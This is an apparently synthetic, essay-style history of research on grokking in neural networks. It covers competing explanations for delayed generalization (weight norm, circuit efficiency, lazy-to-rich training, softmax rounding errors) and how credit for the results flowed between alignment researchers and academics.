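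For group networks, the program builds an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly. It calculates how much higher the right answer scores than any other answer in the idealized network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is large enough that this difference can't overturn it, the real network must also give the right answer.

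Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of the networks they had trained on S5 were at least 95% accurate, and did so about three times faster than by trying every input. Using only the matrix account or only the coset account, they could not get a guarantee that was both useful and faster than trying every input. By this test, neither earlier explanation was complete, although each team's experiments had supported its own.

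For the other 55% of networks, the guarantee was weaker. The interpretation may be incomplete, but a guarantee can also be weak when the interpretation is right. A real network differs from its idealized version by many small errors with no pattern, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up instead of canceling out. Gross and colleagues named the accumulation of these errors as a main obstacle. A weak guarantee is therefore only mild evidence against an interpretation, though a strong one is good evidence for it.

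In modular addition, the method revealed a gap in the explanation of the neuron layer. Without an account of how the neurons work, a proof has to run the layer on all p² input pairs, which amounts to having no explanation of it. The integral let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights.

### What remains of the original account

None of these studies found a mistake in the description of the circles in Nanda's transformer, its cosine scores or its use of attention to multiply. The MIT group also found the same algorithm in its own network with ordinary attention.

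Later work narrowed the claim that networks generally add this way. Zhong and colleagues, on the academic side, showed that whether a network does so depends on attention, and He and colleagues found that the number of frequencies also depends on the network. Nanda and colleagues had some warning of this, since their formula fitted some of their own networks less well, but they did not identify a second algorithm.

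The matrix-based account of how networks compose permutations needed the most revision. Alignment researchers proposed it within a month of the original paper, and Stander and colleagues, who were outsiders, corrected it with the proposers' help. They thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

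## Why generalization comes late: the competing explanations

Knowing the algorithm a network ends up with does not explain why the network takes thousands of steps to rely on it. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the delay, and they disagree mainly about whether grokking needs weight decay.

Early evidence was mixed on whether networks need regularization to generalize. Nanda and colleagues' networks did, but OpenAI's best-known run did not. If weight decay is necessary, the delay may simply be the time it takes to shrink the weights. Otherwise, something else must keep changing a network that already gets every training example right.

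### Omnigrok and the size of the weights

The simplest account based on shrinking weights comes from *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues at MIT summarized a network's weights with one number, the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They trained networks with the norm fixed at different values and plotted the resulting losses against it.

The training loss has the shape of an L. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, and stays near zero for every larger norm. The test loss has the shape of a U, with its lowest values in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with large weights quickly fits its training data somewhere to the right of this zone. The training loss is flat there, so weight decay alone moves the network. If decay shrinks the norm w at a rate γ, then

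w(t) ≈ w₀ · e^(−γt)

and the network reaches the zone, at norm w_c, after about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps. Halving the decay doubles the delay, and without decay the network never generalizes.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. With starting weights twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with weak decay and generalized sooner with strong decay. Its time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay, while its time to fit the training data did not depend on the decay. With starting weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly in every case.

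They then produced grokking on ordinary data by using fewer training examples and larger starting weights.

| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 of 60,000 | Larger than usual | Quick fit, much later rise in test accuracy |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 6 times the usual size | Fit within 100 steps, generalization from about step 1,000 |
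| Molecules | 200 | 3 times the usual size | Sharp drop in test loss at about step 10,000 |

The effect was mostly weaker than on arithmetic tables, and training on the reviews and molecules showed no delay with standard starting weights. This helps explain why engineers rarely see grokking. But the molecule runs used no weight decay, so by the formula above the network should never have generalized. Liu and colleagues inferred that the training method itself favored certain solutions, an effect called implicit regularization.

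Liu and colleagues also needed to explain why arithmetic tables produce grokking when the weights start at the standard size. They argued that the right size depends on how well the network has arranged its symbols. The later layers have to distinguish only about p different sums when the symbols are well arranged, but about p² separate pairs when they are jumbled, which takes larger weights. Starting weights that suit the jumbled symbols are therefore too large once the symbols are in order. When they held the weight norm at a small value throughout training, the delay almost disappeared.

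This explanation is probably too simple. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, find the mechanism plausible but doubt that the good solutions all lie in a single spherical shell. The formula also fails for the transformer Nanda analyzed. Its weight decay removed 0.1% of every weight per step, so 8,000 steps of unopposed decay would have made the weights about 3,000 times smaller, far too small to give confident answers. The training loss must have counteracted the decay throughout, but the formula assumes that nothing does.

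### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a team that included Rohin Shah, compared circuits within the network instead of measuring the network as a whole. They called a circuit efficient if it gives the right answers high scores using small weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so over a long training run the network's output comes to depend more on the more efficient circuit. A network groks if the circuit that generalizes is more efficient than the one that memorizes but takes longer to learn.

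Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Memorization needs more weight with each new example, while the general rule needs the same amount regardless. As a made-up example, suppose memorizing takes one unit of weight per example and the rule takes 2,000 units in total. Memorization is then more efficient below 2,000 examples, and the rule is more efficient above that. Varma and colleagues called this crossover the critical dataset size.

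Nanda and Lieberum had argued informally for the same crossover in August 2022. They searched for it by hand on the addition of ordinary five-digit numbers and got a network to grok on just 700 examples. They also reported that weaker weight decay only delayed generalization. That fits the efficiency account, because even a small penalty on large weights eventually favors the more efficient circuit.

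Varma and colleagues used the critical size to predict two effects that they presented as new:

- **Ungrokking:** a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size.
- **Semi-grokking:** a network trained on close to the critical number of examples, where neither circuit is clearly cheaper, should generalize late and only partly.

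"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" reports both of the effects it predicted. In semi-grokking, a network generalizes late and only partially. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized stops doing so when it is trained further on a small enough dataset. Ungrokking is especially good evidence for the efficiency explanation, because the Omnigrok picture and Millidge's random walk give no obvious reason for a network to lose a rule that still fits all of its training data.

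In principle, the account requires only that something favors efficient circuits. Weight decay is the obvious candidate, but it cannot have played that role in OpenAI's division run.

The strength of weight decay matters a great deal in networks that use it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, call weight decay the dominant control parameter and report that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of values. In one comparison, none of the five networks with a decay of 0.002 generalized, while all five networks in a second group, with a decay of 0.0005, did. But the second group also had twice the width and three times the learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decay.

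Their results also show that chance strongly affects the delay. In another experiment, they trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds. Four generalized, with delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized when training ended at step 400,000. Differences between a few runs are therefore weak evidence of which setting causes a delay.

### From lazy to rich training

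Learning theorists looked for the cause of the delay in the network's features, meaning the quantities it computes internally and bases its answers on. In lazy training these barely change. The weights move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network f behaves almost like a linear model:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f measures how much each weight affects the output. In lazy training it keeps its starting value, so the network can only recombine the features it got from random initialization. In rich training, the features themselves change.

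Kumar and colleagues argued in 2024 that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich training. The network first fits its examples using its random starting features, which suit the task badly, and learns better ones only later. They demonstrated this in two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. Multiplying a network's output by a larger constant makes its training lazier, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. It also lengthened the delay between fitting the examples and generalizing.

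Also in 2024, Lyu and colleagues proved that a similar transition happens in networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. Early in training, such a network stays close to the solution that a lazy network would find. Later it switches sharply to one with a large margin for the size of its weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, give the time of the switch as roughly

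(1/λ) · log α

where λ is the strength of the decay and α the scale of the starting weights. (Their first author is not the Kumar who proposed the transition from lazy to rich training.)

This is almost the formula from *Omnigrok*, so the two accounts agree on how the delay depends on weight decay when it is used. Lyu and colleagues also describe the solution that the network leaves and the one it reaches. Kumar and colleagues' experiments matter more for the dispute, because their networks generalized late without weight decay. However, those networks were shallow and trained on squared error, whereas most grokking experiments use a different loss.

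### Models that are not neural networks

Miller and colleagues found grokking in linear regression, which has no features to learn. Each input was a number x and three distracting quantities, x², x³ and sin(100x). They gave the model starting weights of 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each distracting quantity, then trained it on two examples. The model classified both training examples correctly long before it did well on new ones.

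Miller and colleagues admit that grokking in linear regression took a very specific setup. It appeared more naturally in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that makes predictions for a new input based on its similarity to the training inputs. In both kinds of model, grokking disappeared when they removed the penalty on complexity, which for linear regression is weight decay. They suggest that grokking can occur in any model trained to balance error against complexity, if training reaches an accurate but complex solution first.

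Mallinar and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024 with recursive feature machines, which involve neither a neural network nor gradient descent. The method repeats two steps. It first fits the training data using a measure of similarity between inputs. It then works out which directions in the input affect the fitted function f most, and changes the measure to emphasize them, using the matrix

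M = average over training examples of ∇f(x) · ∇f(x)ᵀ

where the gradient describes how f responds to each part of the input. On modular arithmetic, these machines fit the training data perfectly while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, and then generalized after further rounds. They also arrived at the same kind of Fourier algorithm as Nanda's transformer. The machines have no network weights for weight decay to shrink, so a slow improvement in features can be enough to produce the delay.

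Grokking occurred both in linear models that learned no features and in feature machines that had no network to regularize. No single mechanism described so far explains both cases. Grokking may be a name for any case in which a model finds a poor solution quickly and a good one slowly, with different causes in different models.

### Slingshots and rounding errors

Another line of research on neural networks began in June 2022, when Thilak and colleagues at Apple described sudden spikes in the training loss, which they called slingshots. They used Adam, a common training method that divides each weight's update by a running average of how large its recent gradients have been. After a network had memorized its examples, long stretches of almost zero loss alternated with spikes, and test accuracy often jumped at the same time. Networks could generalize this way without weight decay, so slingshots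 might explain late generalization when weight decay is absent.

Two months later, Nanda and Lieberum traced the spikes in their own network to rounding. A network turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest loss above zero that the software could compute for an example was 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Below that, the loss and its gradient became exactly zero, as though the example had been removed from the training set. They thought the network then began to treat such examples like unseen data, and that Adam's running averages prolonged the error enough to cause a spike.

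With 64-bit numbers in the softmax, the spikes disappeared and the network still grokked, so slingshots were not necessary for grokking. Rounding did not fully explain them, since networks trained on small random batches still had occasional milder spikes at 64 bits. The forum post mentions all this in a list of loose observations near the end.

### How rounding can prevent grokking

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues at Imperial College London, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), investigated whether rounding also prevents networks from generalizing, a problem they call softmax collapse. Suppose all the other answers' terms in the softmax add up to only e⁻¹⁷ (about 0.00000004) of the right answer's term. 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + 0.00000004 to exactly 1, so the right answer gets a probability of exactly 1 and training stops pushing its score up. If this happens to most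 of the examples, the network stops learning anything useful.

Networks get into this state because they can lower the loss without improving their answers. If there are two candidate answers, and the right one scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing the network's answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimization. Many networks can do it just by making all their weights larger. In a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, for example, making the weights 10% larger makes every score 33% larger. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, once the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates pointed largely in the direction of larger weights. The cosine similarity was up to 0.9 in the output layer, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

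They therefore explained the delay and the complete failure to generalize separately. Growth in the scores delays generalization because it dominates the updates. If the scores grow for long enough, the resulting rounding errors halt learning altogether.

#### Experiments without weight decay

Most of the experiments used addition modulo 113 and no weight decay. A network with two hidden layers never generalized when trained on 40% of the addition table. With more data it began to generalize, then stopped improving when softmax collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. In another run, Prieto and colleagues waited until a network was generalizing and then removed the training signal for the right answers by hand, and progress stopped in much the same way.

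They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this replacement, which they named StableMax, the same network grokked without any regularization when trained on 40% of the table. Its weight norm grew substantially while it generalized. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights, even on the task Nanda and colleagues studied.

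Another change targeted the growth of the scores directly. At each step, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of the gradient g that points along the current weights θ:

g⊥ = g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) · θ

The network could then no longer lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. It generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data, even without weight decay. In one comparison, it generalized faster than a network trained with the best weight decay setting found.

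Memorization also has to be easy for generalization to come late. These networks normally receive each number as a list of 113 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0, which gives every number its own set of weights. When the researchers instead represented each number by a random string of 14 bits, training and test accuracy rose together. Miller and colleagues had lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits.

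These results suggest that weight decay works so well because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which naive loss minimization increases them. At first the loss falls by more than the penalty on the weights rises, so the scores keep growing. Once the two balance, further scaling no longer lowers the sum of loss and penalty, and only updates that change the answers can. Stronger decay makes this happen sooner, although in these tests too much of it prevented the network from generalizing fully.

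Kumar and colleagues could do without weight decay because squared error gives each score a target value. Overshooting the target makes the loss worse, so scaling up the scores eventually stops reducing the loss. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, and neither did networks trained on cross-entropy without regularization. Changing the output scale could not produce grokking in those cases, though it changed the length of the delay in networks that generalized anyway. The transition from lazy to rich training may describe what happens when a network generalizes, but it does not explain why many networks never do.

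#### The two original results

Differences in the amount of training data may explain much of the original conflict. Nanda's transformer trained on 30% of its table, while OpenAI's division run used half. As Prieto and colleagues point out, Power and colleagues had already found that networks can grok without regularization if the training set is large enough. With less data, memorization is easier and the scores reach the rounding limit sooner.

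The experiments differ in more than the sizes of their training sets. Nanda and colleagues computed the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which delays softmax collapse. Collapse could still have stopped their unregularized networks, as it did the 64-bit network that Prieto and colleagues trained on 40% of the table. A small constant that Adam adds to the average it divides by could also have stopped them. When the gradients become much smaller than this constant, the updates shrink to almost nothing. Prieto and colleagues found that this sometimes stopped grokking before softmax collapse could.

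Prieto and colleagues cite the peer-reviewed paper that grew out of the forum post, not the post itself. They credit Nanda and colleagues with showing that a very similar mechanism can explain slingshots, but add that Nanda and colleagues did not use it to explain anything about grokking beyond the spikes. This description is fair, since the alignment researchers found the rounding error and removed it to study the circuit, while the academics ran experiments on the error itself.

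### A corrected softmax

StableMax leaves room for doubt because it changes the loss as well as the rounding. It is equivalent to taking a kind of logarithm of every score before applying the ordinary softmax. A cleaner test would keep the ordinary loss and compute it accurately.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, published such a test in October 2026. Let m be the right answer's lead over all the other answers combined. Standard software calculates the gradient for the right answer's score as

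1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1

and the equivalent expression

−e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The standard version rounds to zero when m exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. The other version remains accurate for much larger leads.

The Google DeepMind team also worked out how rounding causes slingshots. When most examples are past the limit, the gradients almost vanish, and so does the running average that Adam divides by. A few examples then drift back below the limit and their gradients return. Adam divides these by a tiny number, which produces a huge step and a spike in the loss. With the accurate formula, the spikes disappeared.

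The correction mattered most without weight decay. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, a network trained with the standard loss reached 61% test accuracy, then hit the rounding limit at about step 1,250, and its accuracy fell to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%. This is good evidence that rounding had prevented further generalization, since the loss was otherwise the same.

With weight decay, the correction helped less. On addition modulo 31, average test accuracy was 94% with the standard loss and 100% with the corrected one, and all five corrected networks grokked faster. In this setting, slingshots hindered grokking. They can look helpful in a network with layer normalization but no weight decay. Larger weights before the normalization step do not affect the scores, but they make each later update smaller relative to the weights. Barron and colleagues compare this to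 accidentally lowering the learning rate, which would help explain why Thilak and colleagues saw accuracy jump after spikes.

Barron and colleagues also calculated how far the scores grow under weight decay. The lead settles at about log(1/ε), where ε is the constant that Adam adds to its average. With the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸, the lead is 18.4, slightly past the 32-bit limit of 16.6 at which standard software goes wrong. They note that such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so this explains more about grokking experiments than about large language models.

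### What is already there before the network generalizes

Two further studies from 2026 examined how much of the solution a network has at the end of memorization, and what changes after that.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. He saved each network when it first reached 99% training accuracy, at which point its accuracy on unseen pairs was 0%. He then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and the shifts of the waves at that frequency, and built a new network from perfect waves with the same frequencies and shifts. The rebuilt networks averaged 85.2% on unseen pairs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, no better than guessing.

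Most of the information needed for a general solution, including most of the right frequencies and shifts, was therefore in the weights thousands of steps before the networks could use it. But the networks did not yet have a working algorithm. Swaroop's procedure gave every neuron perfect waves of equal strength. When he instead used the strengths and biases that the networks had learned, accuracy was much lower, between 37% and 63% depending on how many wrong answers the training data contained.

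This is hard to reconcile with a purely lazy start. As in Gromov's solution, each neuron's output shift has to equal the sum of its two input shifts. Random weights do not satisfy this rule, so training must have changed the features before memorization was complete. In the network Nanda analyzed, the progress measures began to change at about the time memorization ended. Swaroop used a different design, which could explain why the features changed earlier. All his main experiments used weight decay, so they do not show whether the same structure would form without it.

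Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, of the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft AI, proved that late generalization can happen while the training loss stays almost level at a value far above zero. In most explanations, it happens when this loss is close to zero. The loss can remain high even at 100% training accuracy if the network gives its correct answers with little confidence. In one theorem, accuracy on unseen pairs rises from 0% to 100% while the loss stays close to that of a network that gives all answers equal probability.

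The theorems require specially constructed starting weights and an unusual training rule. Apart from weight decay, every step has the same length no matter how small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. Experiments from random starting weights behaved similarly. In all 20 runs on addition modulo 31, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 0% to over 90% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while the training loss varied by less than 8%.

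During these runs, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the network's current features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did. So part of the delay occurred because the network's own output layer took time to use features that were already good enough.

Rounding error cannot explain a delay at such a high loss. It is a strong explanation for networks that never generalize, but the delay can occur even when the arithmetic is accurate, as it also did in Nanda's 64-bit runs.

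### Where the dispute stands

By October 2026, research had shown that grokking can occur without weight decay. Whether it needs weight decay in a particular case depends on the model, the loss, the amount of data and even the precision of the arithmetic. The table lists cases of grokking without weight decay.

| Experiment | Model and task | Loss | Late generalization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Transformer, division, half the table | Standard cross-entropy | Yes |
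| Nanda and colleagues | Transformer, addition, 30% of the table | Cross-entropy with 64-bit softmax | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two-layer networks | Squared error | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues | Linear regression | Squared error | No |
| Prieto and colleagues | Two hidden layers, addition, 40% of the table | Standard cross-entropy | No |
| Prieto and colleagues | The same | StableMax | Yes |

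Researchers also broadly agree that networks build the general solution gradually. They disagree about when this starts, but none of the recent studies revives the idea that a network finds the solution by a random walk.

The role of efficiency is less clear. The weights grew in the StableMax runs, which contradicts any account in which they must shrink. This does not refute Varma and colleagues, because a circuit can be efficient at any overall size. Efficiency depends on how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others for a given weight norm. Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to increase this lead relative to the norm in a large class of networks, even after they have fitted their training data and without any weight decay. Prieto and colleagues argue that rounding errors stop this process early. If so, ordinary training already favors efficient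 circuits, and weight decay speeds this up and keeps the scores below the level where rounding interferes.

That would reconcile the two accounts, but it is an inference from separate results. Ungrokking would be a useful test, because Varma and colleagues demonstrated it in networks with weight decay and the rounding account does not obviously explain it. If networks with an accurately computed loss and no weight decay also forgot the general rule when trained on too few examples, efficiency would look like the more basic explanation. If they kept the rule, weight decay would do more than prevent runaway scores.

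The abruptness of the change also remains unexplained. Nanda had no rigorous explanation for it, and Prieto and colleagues, who can remove the delay altogether, list the suddenness of grokking under weight decay as a question for future work. They suspect that weight decay changes the effective size of the training steps.

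## How results travelled, who gets credit, and what would have happened anyway

### From a forum post to a conference

Nanda and Lieberum published the algorithm in August 2022 in a forum post and an accompanying notebook, a web document with code that readers can run. Nanda called the notebook the paper and wrote the post as an overview of it.

A larger team then wrote a conventional paper. Nanda says it was rejected twice by arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers share preprints. It appeared there on 12 January 2023. The conference version followed on 1 February, and Nanda and colleagues presented it at ICLR in Kigali in the first week of May, almost nine months after the post. ICLR ranked it among its top 25% of papers.

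Nanda and colleagues chose "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" as the subject area for their ICLR submission. This area covers AI safety and interpretability along with fairness, privacy and ethics, so the paper probably went to reviewers who knew more about interpretability than about learning theory. The review was double-blind, but the forum post had carried Nanda's and Lieberum's names since August, so a reviewer who followed the subject could easily have guessed who wrote the paper.

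Physicists at MIT and the University of Maryland cited the post before the reviewed version appeared. Liu and colleagues credited it in the conference version of their first grokking paper, and Gromov (2023) cited it in *Grokking modular arithmetic* on 6 January 2023.

Results also moved the other way. Eric Michaud of the MIT group took the two directions in which a trained network's symbols form a circle and plotted the symbols' positions before training along them. The symbols already seemed to form a rough circle. Nanda told a reader this was his favorite evidence that training strengthens useful structure that the random starting weights happen to contain.

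Readers of the post did some of the work of reviewers. One argued that the abrupt change was a side effect of the Adam training method, using a model with 101 weights as an example. The model can memorize its data by setting the first 100 weights to 1 (solution M), or generalize by setting only the last weight to 1 (solution G). Any mixture of the two also fits:

a·M + (1 − a)·G

Plain gradient descent would end at a = 1/101, where the model relies almost entirely on the general rule. Adam moves every weight at about the same speed, so it would first reach a = 1/2, and weight decay would later pull it toward 1/101. In January 2023 the same reader ran the model, found that it never grokked, and withdrew the argument. Adam also rescales the forces that resist weight decay, so decay affected all the weights alike. The original argument remains on the page below the correction, so later readers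 can see why it fails.

### What changed between the post and the paper

Nanda and colleagues kept the algorithm and most of the evidence for it, but changed the main claim and tested more networks.

| | Forum post, August 2022 | Paper, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Grokking is closely related to phase changes, in which a network gains an ability abruptly | Reverse-engineering a network can supply progress measures |
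| Networks | One in detail, several others less thoroughly | Five of the same design, plus others with different depths, moduli, amounts of data and regularization |
| Stages of training | Five, some of them overlapping | Three, then a stable period |
| Why circuits form abruptly | Main text | Appendix |
| Alignment | A section of its own | A short passage in the introduction |
| Slingshots | An explanation based on rounding errors | A brief appendix note |

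Jacob Steinhardt suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures, according to the paper's statement of contributions. Nanda had already used the phrase in the post to describe excluded loss, so the suggestion mainly changed the emphasis. It also connected the work to the parity results of Barak and colleagues. The team thanked Ben Edelman, who co-wrote those results, for feedback. They also thanked Stephen Casper, who criticized their choice of problem later that year.

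The added experiments showed how easily the delay disappears. Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the addition table modulo 113 grokked. With 60% or more they generalized at once, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, the original weight decay was too weak, so the team had to multiply it by five. For addition modulo 401, they tried six strengths of weight decay, and the networks generalized immediately with all of them.

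They also tried other forms of regularization. Networks trained with moderate dropout grokked in all three runs at each of two settings, but networks with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight never did. The team guessed that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Fourier multiplication algorithm needs it spread over many.

Nanda later wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, but he gave most of the credit to Lawrence Chan. Chan did nearly all the work of adapting the paper to academic conventions, which Nanda found tedious. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from preparing the paper for review with someone who knew what reviewers expected. At least one mistake remained. An appendix states that weaker weight decay slows grokking but then reverses the figures, giving about 3,000 epochs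 for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for a decay of 3.

Nanda regretted that some of the more interesting speculation, about why training builds circuits with several parts, ended up in an appendix. When a text repeats itself, a transformer can use two attention heads to predict the next symbol. One head records which symbol came before each position, and the other uses this to find the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed. In a task with random symbols and one repeated stretch, neither head lowers the loss without the other, so it is unclear why training would start to build either.

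Nanda thought the most likely explanation was that random starting weights contain weak versions of many circuits. Each head would then be slightly useful from the start, and as either improved, the other would become more useful, so the final change would be abrupt. He had little direct evidence for this.

The forum format also let researchers mention observations they had not followed up. Nanda wrote in a footnote that he did not understand a second, tiny change at epoch 43,000 and had ended his analysis before it. The rounding error behind slingshots was another such observation, and academics did not investigate its effect on grokking until years later.

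### How far the work spread

In a later review of the post and the paper, Nanda reported more than 100 citations in less than a year. He cautioned that many of these were nominal, often citing the paper only to show that mechanistic interpretability exists as a field. His Twitter announcement had about 300,000 views and 1,000 likes.

Nanda estimated that peer review accounted for some of the benefit to the field's growth, but probably less than half. He thought attention on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of the work, while acceptance by ICLR had made it more respectable and easier to cite. This is one participant's impression, and the two effects are hard to separate. The early citations by Gromov and by Liu and colleagues support him on one point, since both groups found the work without a conference's help.

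Nanda preferred to count the papers that would not exist without his. He gave no total, but he named four that built substantially on the results. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the algorithm to permutations, and Varma and colleagues developed the efficiency account. The other two came from academic machine learning: the MIT paper on the Clock and the Pizza, and the proof by Morwani and colleagues that waves give the largest margin. This short list is better evidence of influence than the citation total. Varma and Shah, who co-wrote the efficiency paper, had also discussed the forum post with Nanda before he published it.

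The work also became teaching material. Grokking was an optional topic in ARENA, a course that trains people for alignment research. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes replicating the work with another programmer at the Recurse Center, after a group there had gone through most of the course. Balcells found the topic harder than the rest of ARENA.

Academics still use the results. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), Rangamani takes it as established that one-layer transformers learn Fourier multiplication circuits, and studies recurrent networks on the same task. Charlotte Peale and Sílvia Casacuberta presented the paper by Nanda and colleagues to a reading group on 26 February 2026, more than three years after it appeared.

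### Who contributed what

The table lists the main contributions in order. The motive is the one the researchers stated in the work itself.

| Date | Group and affiliation | Stated motive | Channel | New | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, January 2022 | Power and colleagues, OpenAI | Understand generalization | Workshop, then preprint | The delayed jump and the circle plot | Questions from research on double descent |
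| May 2022 | Liu and colleagues, MIT | Understand generalization with tools from physics | Preprint, then conference | A theory of how the symbols line up | The task and the circle plot |
| July 2022 | Barak and colleagues, Harvard, Microsoft Research and the Hebrew University | Explain sudden jumps in learning | Preprint | Hidden progress measures | Grokking, for an additional experiment |
| August 2022 | Nanda and Lieberum, independent | Alignment | Forum post and notebook | The algorithm and excluded loss | The task, and Anthropic's method for reading transformers |
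| October 2022 | Liu and colleagues, MIT | Explain grokking and find it elsewhere | Preprint, then ICLR | Weight size as a cause, and grokking on ordinary data | Power and colleagues' finding |
| January 2023 | Gromov, Meta AI and the University of Maryland | Study basic questions about deep learning | Preprint | Exact weights that solve the task | The task, with earlier accounts as background |
| January 2023 | Nanda and colleagues, independent and Berkeley | Understand how abilities emerge | Preprint, then ICLR | Tests on many more networks | The idea of a progress measure |
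| 2023 | Chughtai and colleagues, with support from SERI MATS | Find out whether networks share algorithms | Preprint | An account of permutations | The algorithm and its progress measures |
| June 2023 | Zhong and colleagues, MIT | Find out whether networks rediscover known algorithms | Preprint | A second algorithm for addition | The first algorithm |
| August 2023 | Pearce and colleagues, Google PAIR | Find out whether models memorize or generalize | Interactive article | How ordinary neurons can add without attention | Nanda's use of Fourier transforms and Gromov's weights |
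| September 2023 | Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Explain grokking | Preprint | Ungrokking and semi-grokking | The competition between two circuits |
| 2025 | Prieto and colleagues, Imperial College London | Explain why grokking often needs regularization | Preprint | Rounding errors that stop generalization | The link between rounding and slingshots |

The groups soon built on one another's work. Nanda and Lieberum relied on a task from OpenAI, and within ten months academics had used their algorithm as a starting point to search for other algorithms. The Google article combines work from both communities by applying Nanda's Fourier analysis to a network without attention and comparing the result with Gromov's solution.

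The table also shows how the academic record can omit alignment. Between August and January, the stated purpose of the same project changed from alignment to understanding how abilities emerge. A historian who read only peer-reviewed papers could easily mistake Nanda and colleagues for academics studying learning, and would then undercount alignment researchers' contributions.

None of the main groups disputes the others' credit. It is harder to say how much later any of these results would have come without one of the groups.

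### Would someone else have found the algorithm?

Gromov's paper is weaker evidence than it seems that someone would have found the algorithm without the forum post. He published his solution six days before the preprint by Nanda and colleagues, used a simpler network and approached the problem as a physicist. But he cites the post, which was almost five months old by then, and summarizes its claim that a person can reverse-engineer the algorithm. He does not say when he derived his weights, so his solution cannot count as an independent discovery.

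The post contained a more specific hint. Nanda had trained a two-layer network without attention, following Liu and colleagues, and found that it learned the same algorithm. Its 256 neurons formed groups of three to seven, one for every possible frequency. Gromov studied the same kind of network and also found waves at every frequency, which anyone who had read that passage would have known to look for.

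Gromov went further than the post in other ways. He derived the weights on paper, and he got networks to grok with plain gradient descent and no regularization, which contradicted the post's claim that grokking requires it. His best-illustrated run trained on 49% of the addition table modulo 97. He also followed the formation of the waves with the inverse participation ratio, a quantity that physicists use to measure how concentrated a wave is:

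IPR = sum over frequencies of |w|⁴

where w is the strength of each frequency in a neuron's input weights, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. The ratio is 1 if the neuron uses a single frequency component, and 1/D if it uses D components equally. Averaged over all neurons, it rose from the very beginning of training and began to rise faster at about the time the network grokked.

For the January paper, Chan used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how far a network concentrates on a few frequencies. Two researchers from different fields published measures of the same property within a week of each other. Both could start from the forum post, but neither needed the other's measure, which suggests that someone would soon have noticed the gradual progress once the waves were known.

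OpenAI and MIT plotted their circles before the post appeared, so those plots did not depend on it. Anyone who recognized the circles' coordinates as cosines and sines had the first step of the algorithm. But the Pizza, a different algorithm, starts from the same circles, so a researcher who guessed the remaining steps from a plot might have guessed wrong.

Nanda first called the algorithm new, then added in a footnote to the post that a friend had come up with it independently while exploring grokking. He does not say whether the friend found it in a trained network or only worked out how one might add. If the friend found it in a network, the discovery depended less on Nanda, but not necessarily less on alignment researchers, since the friend may well have been one. Lieberum might also have finished the analysis himself, since he had already seen the periodic patterns.

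The main evidence on the other side is that nobody published the algorithm in the seven months after OpenAI's preprint, although the experiments took little compute to repeat. Seven months is a short time in most sciences, but it is longer in this field, where at least three other groups published papers related to grokking in that time.

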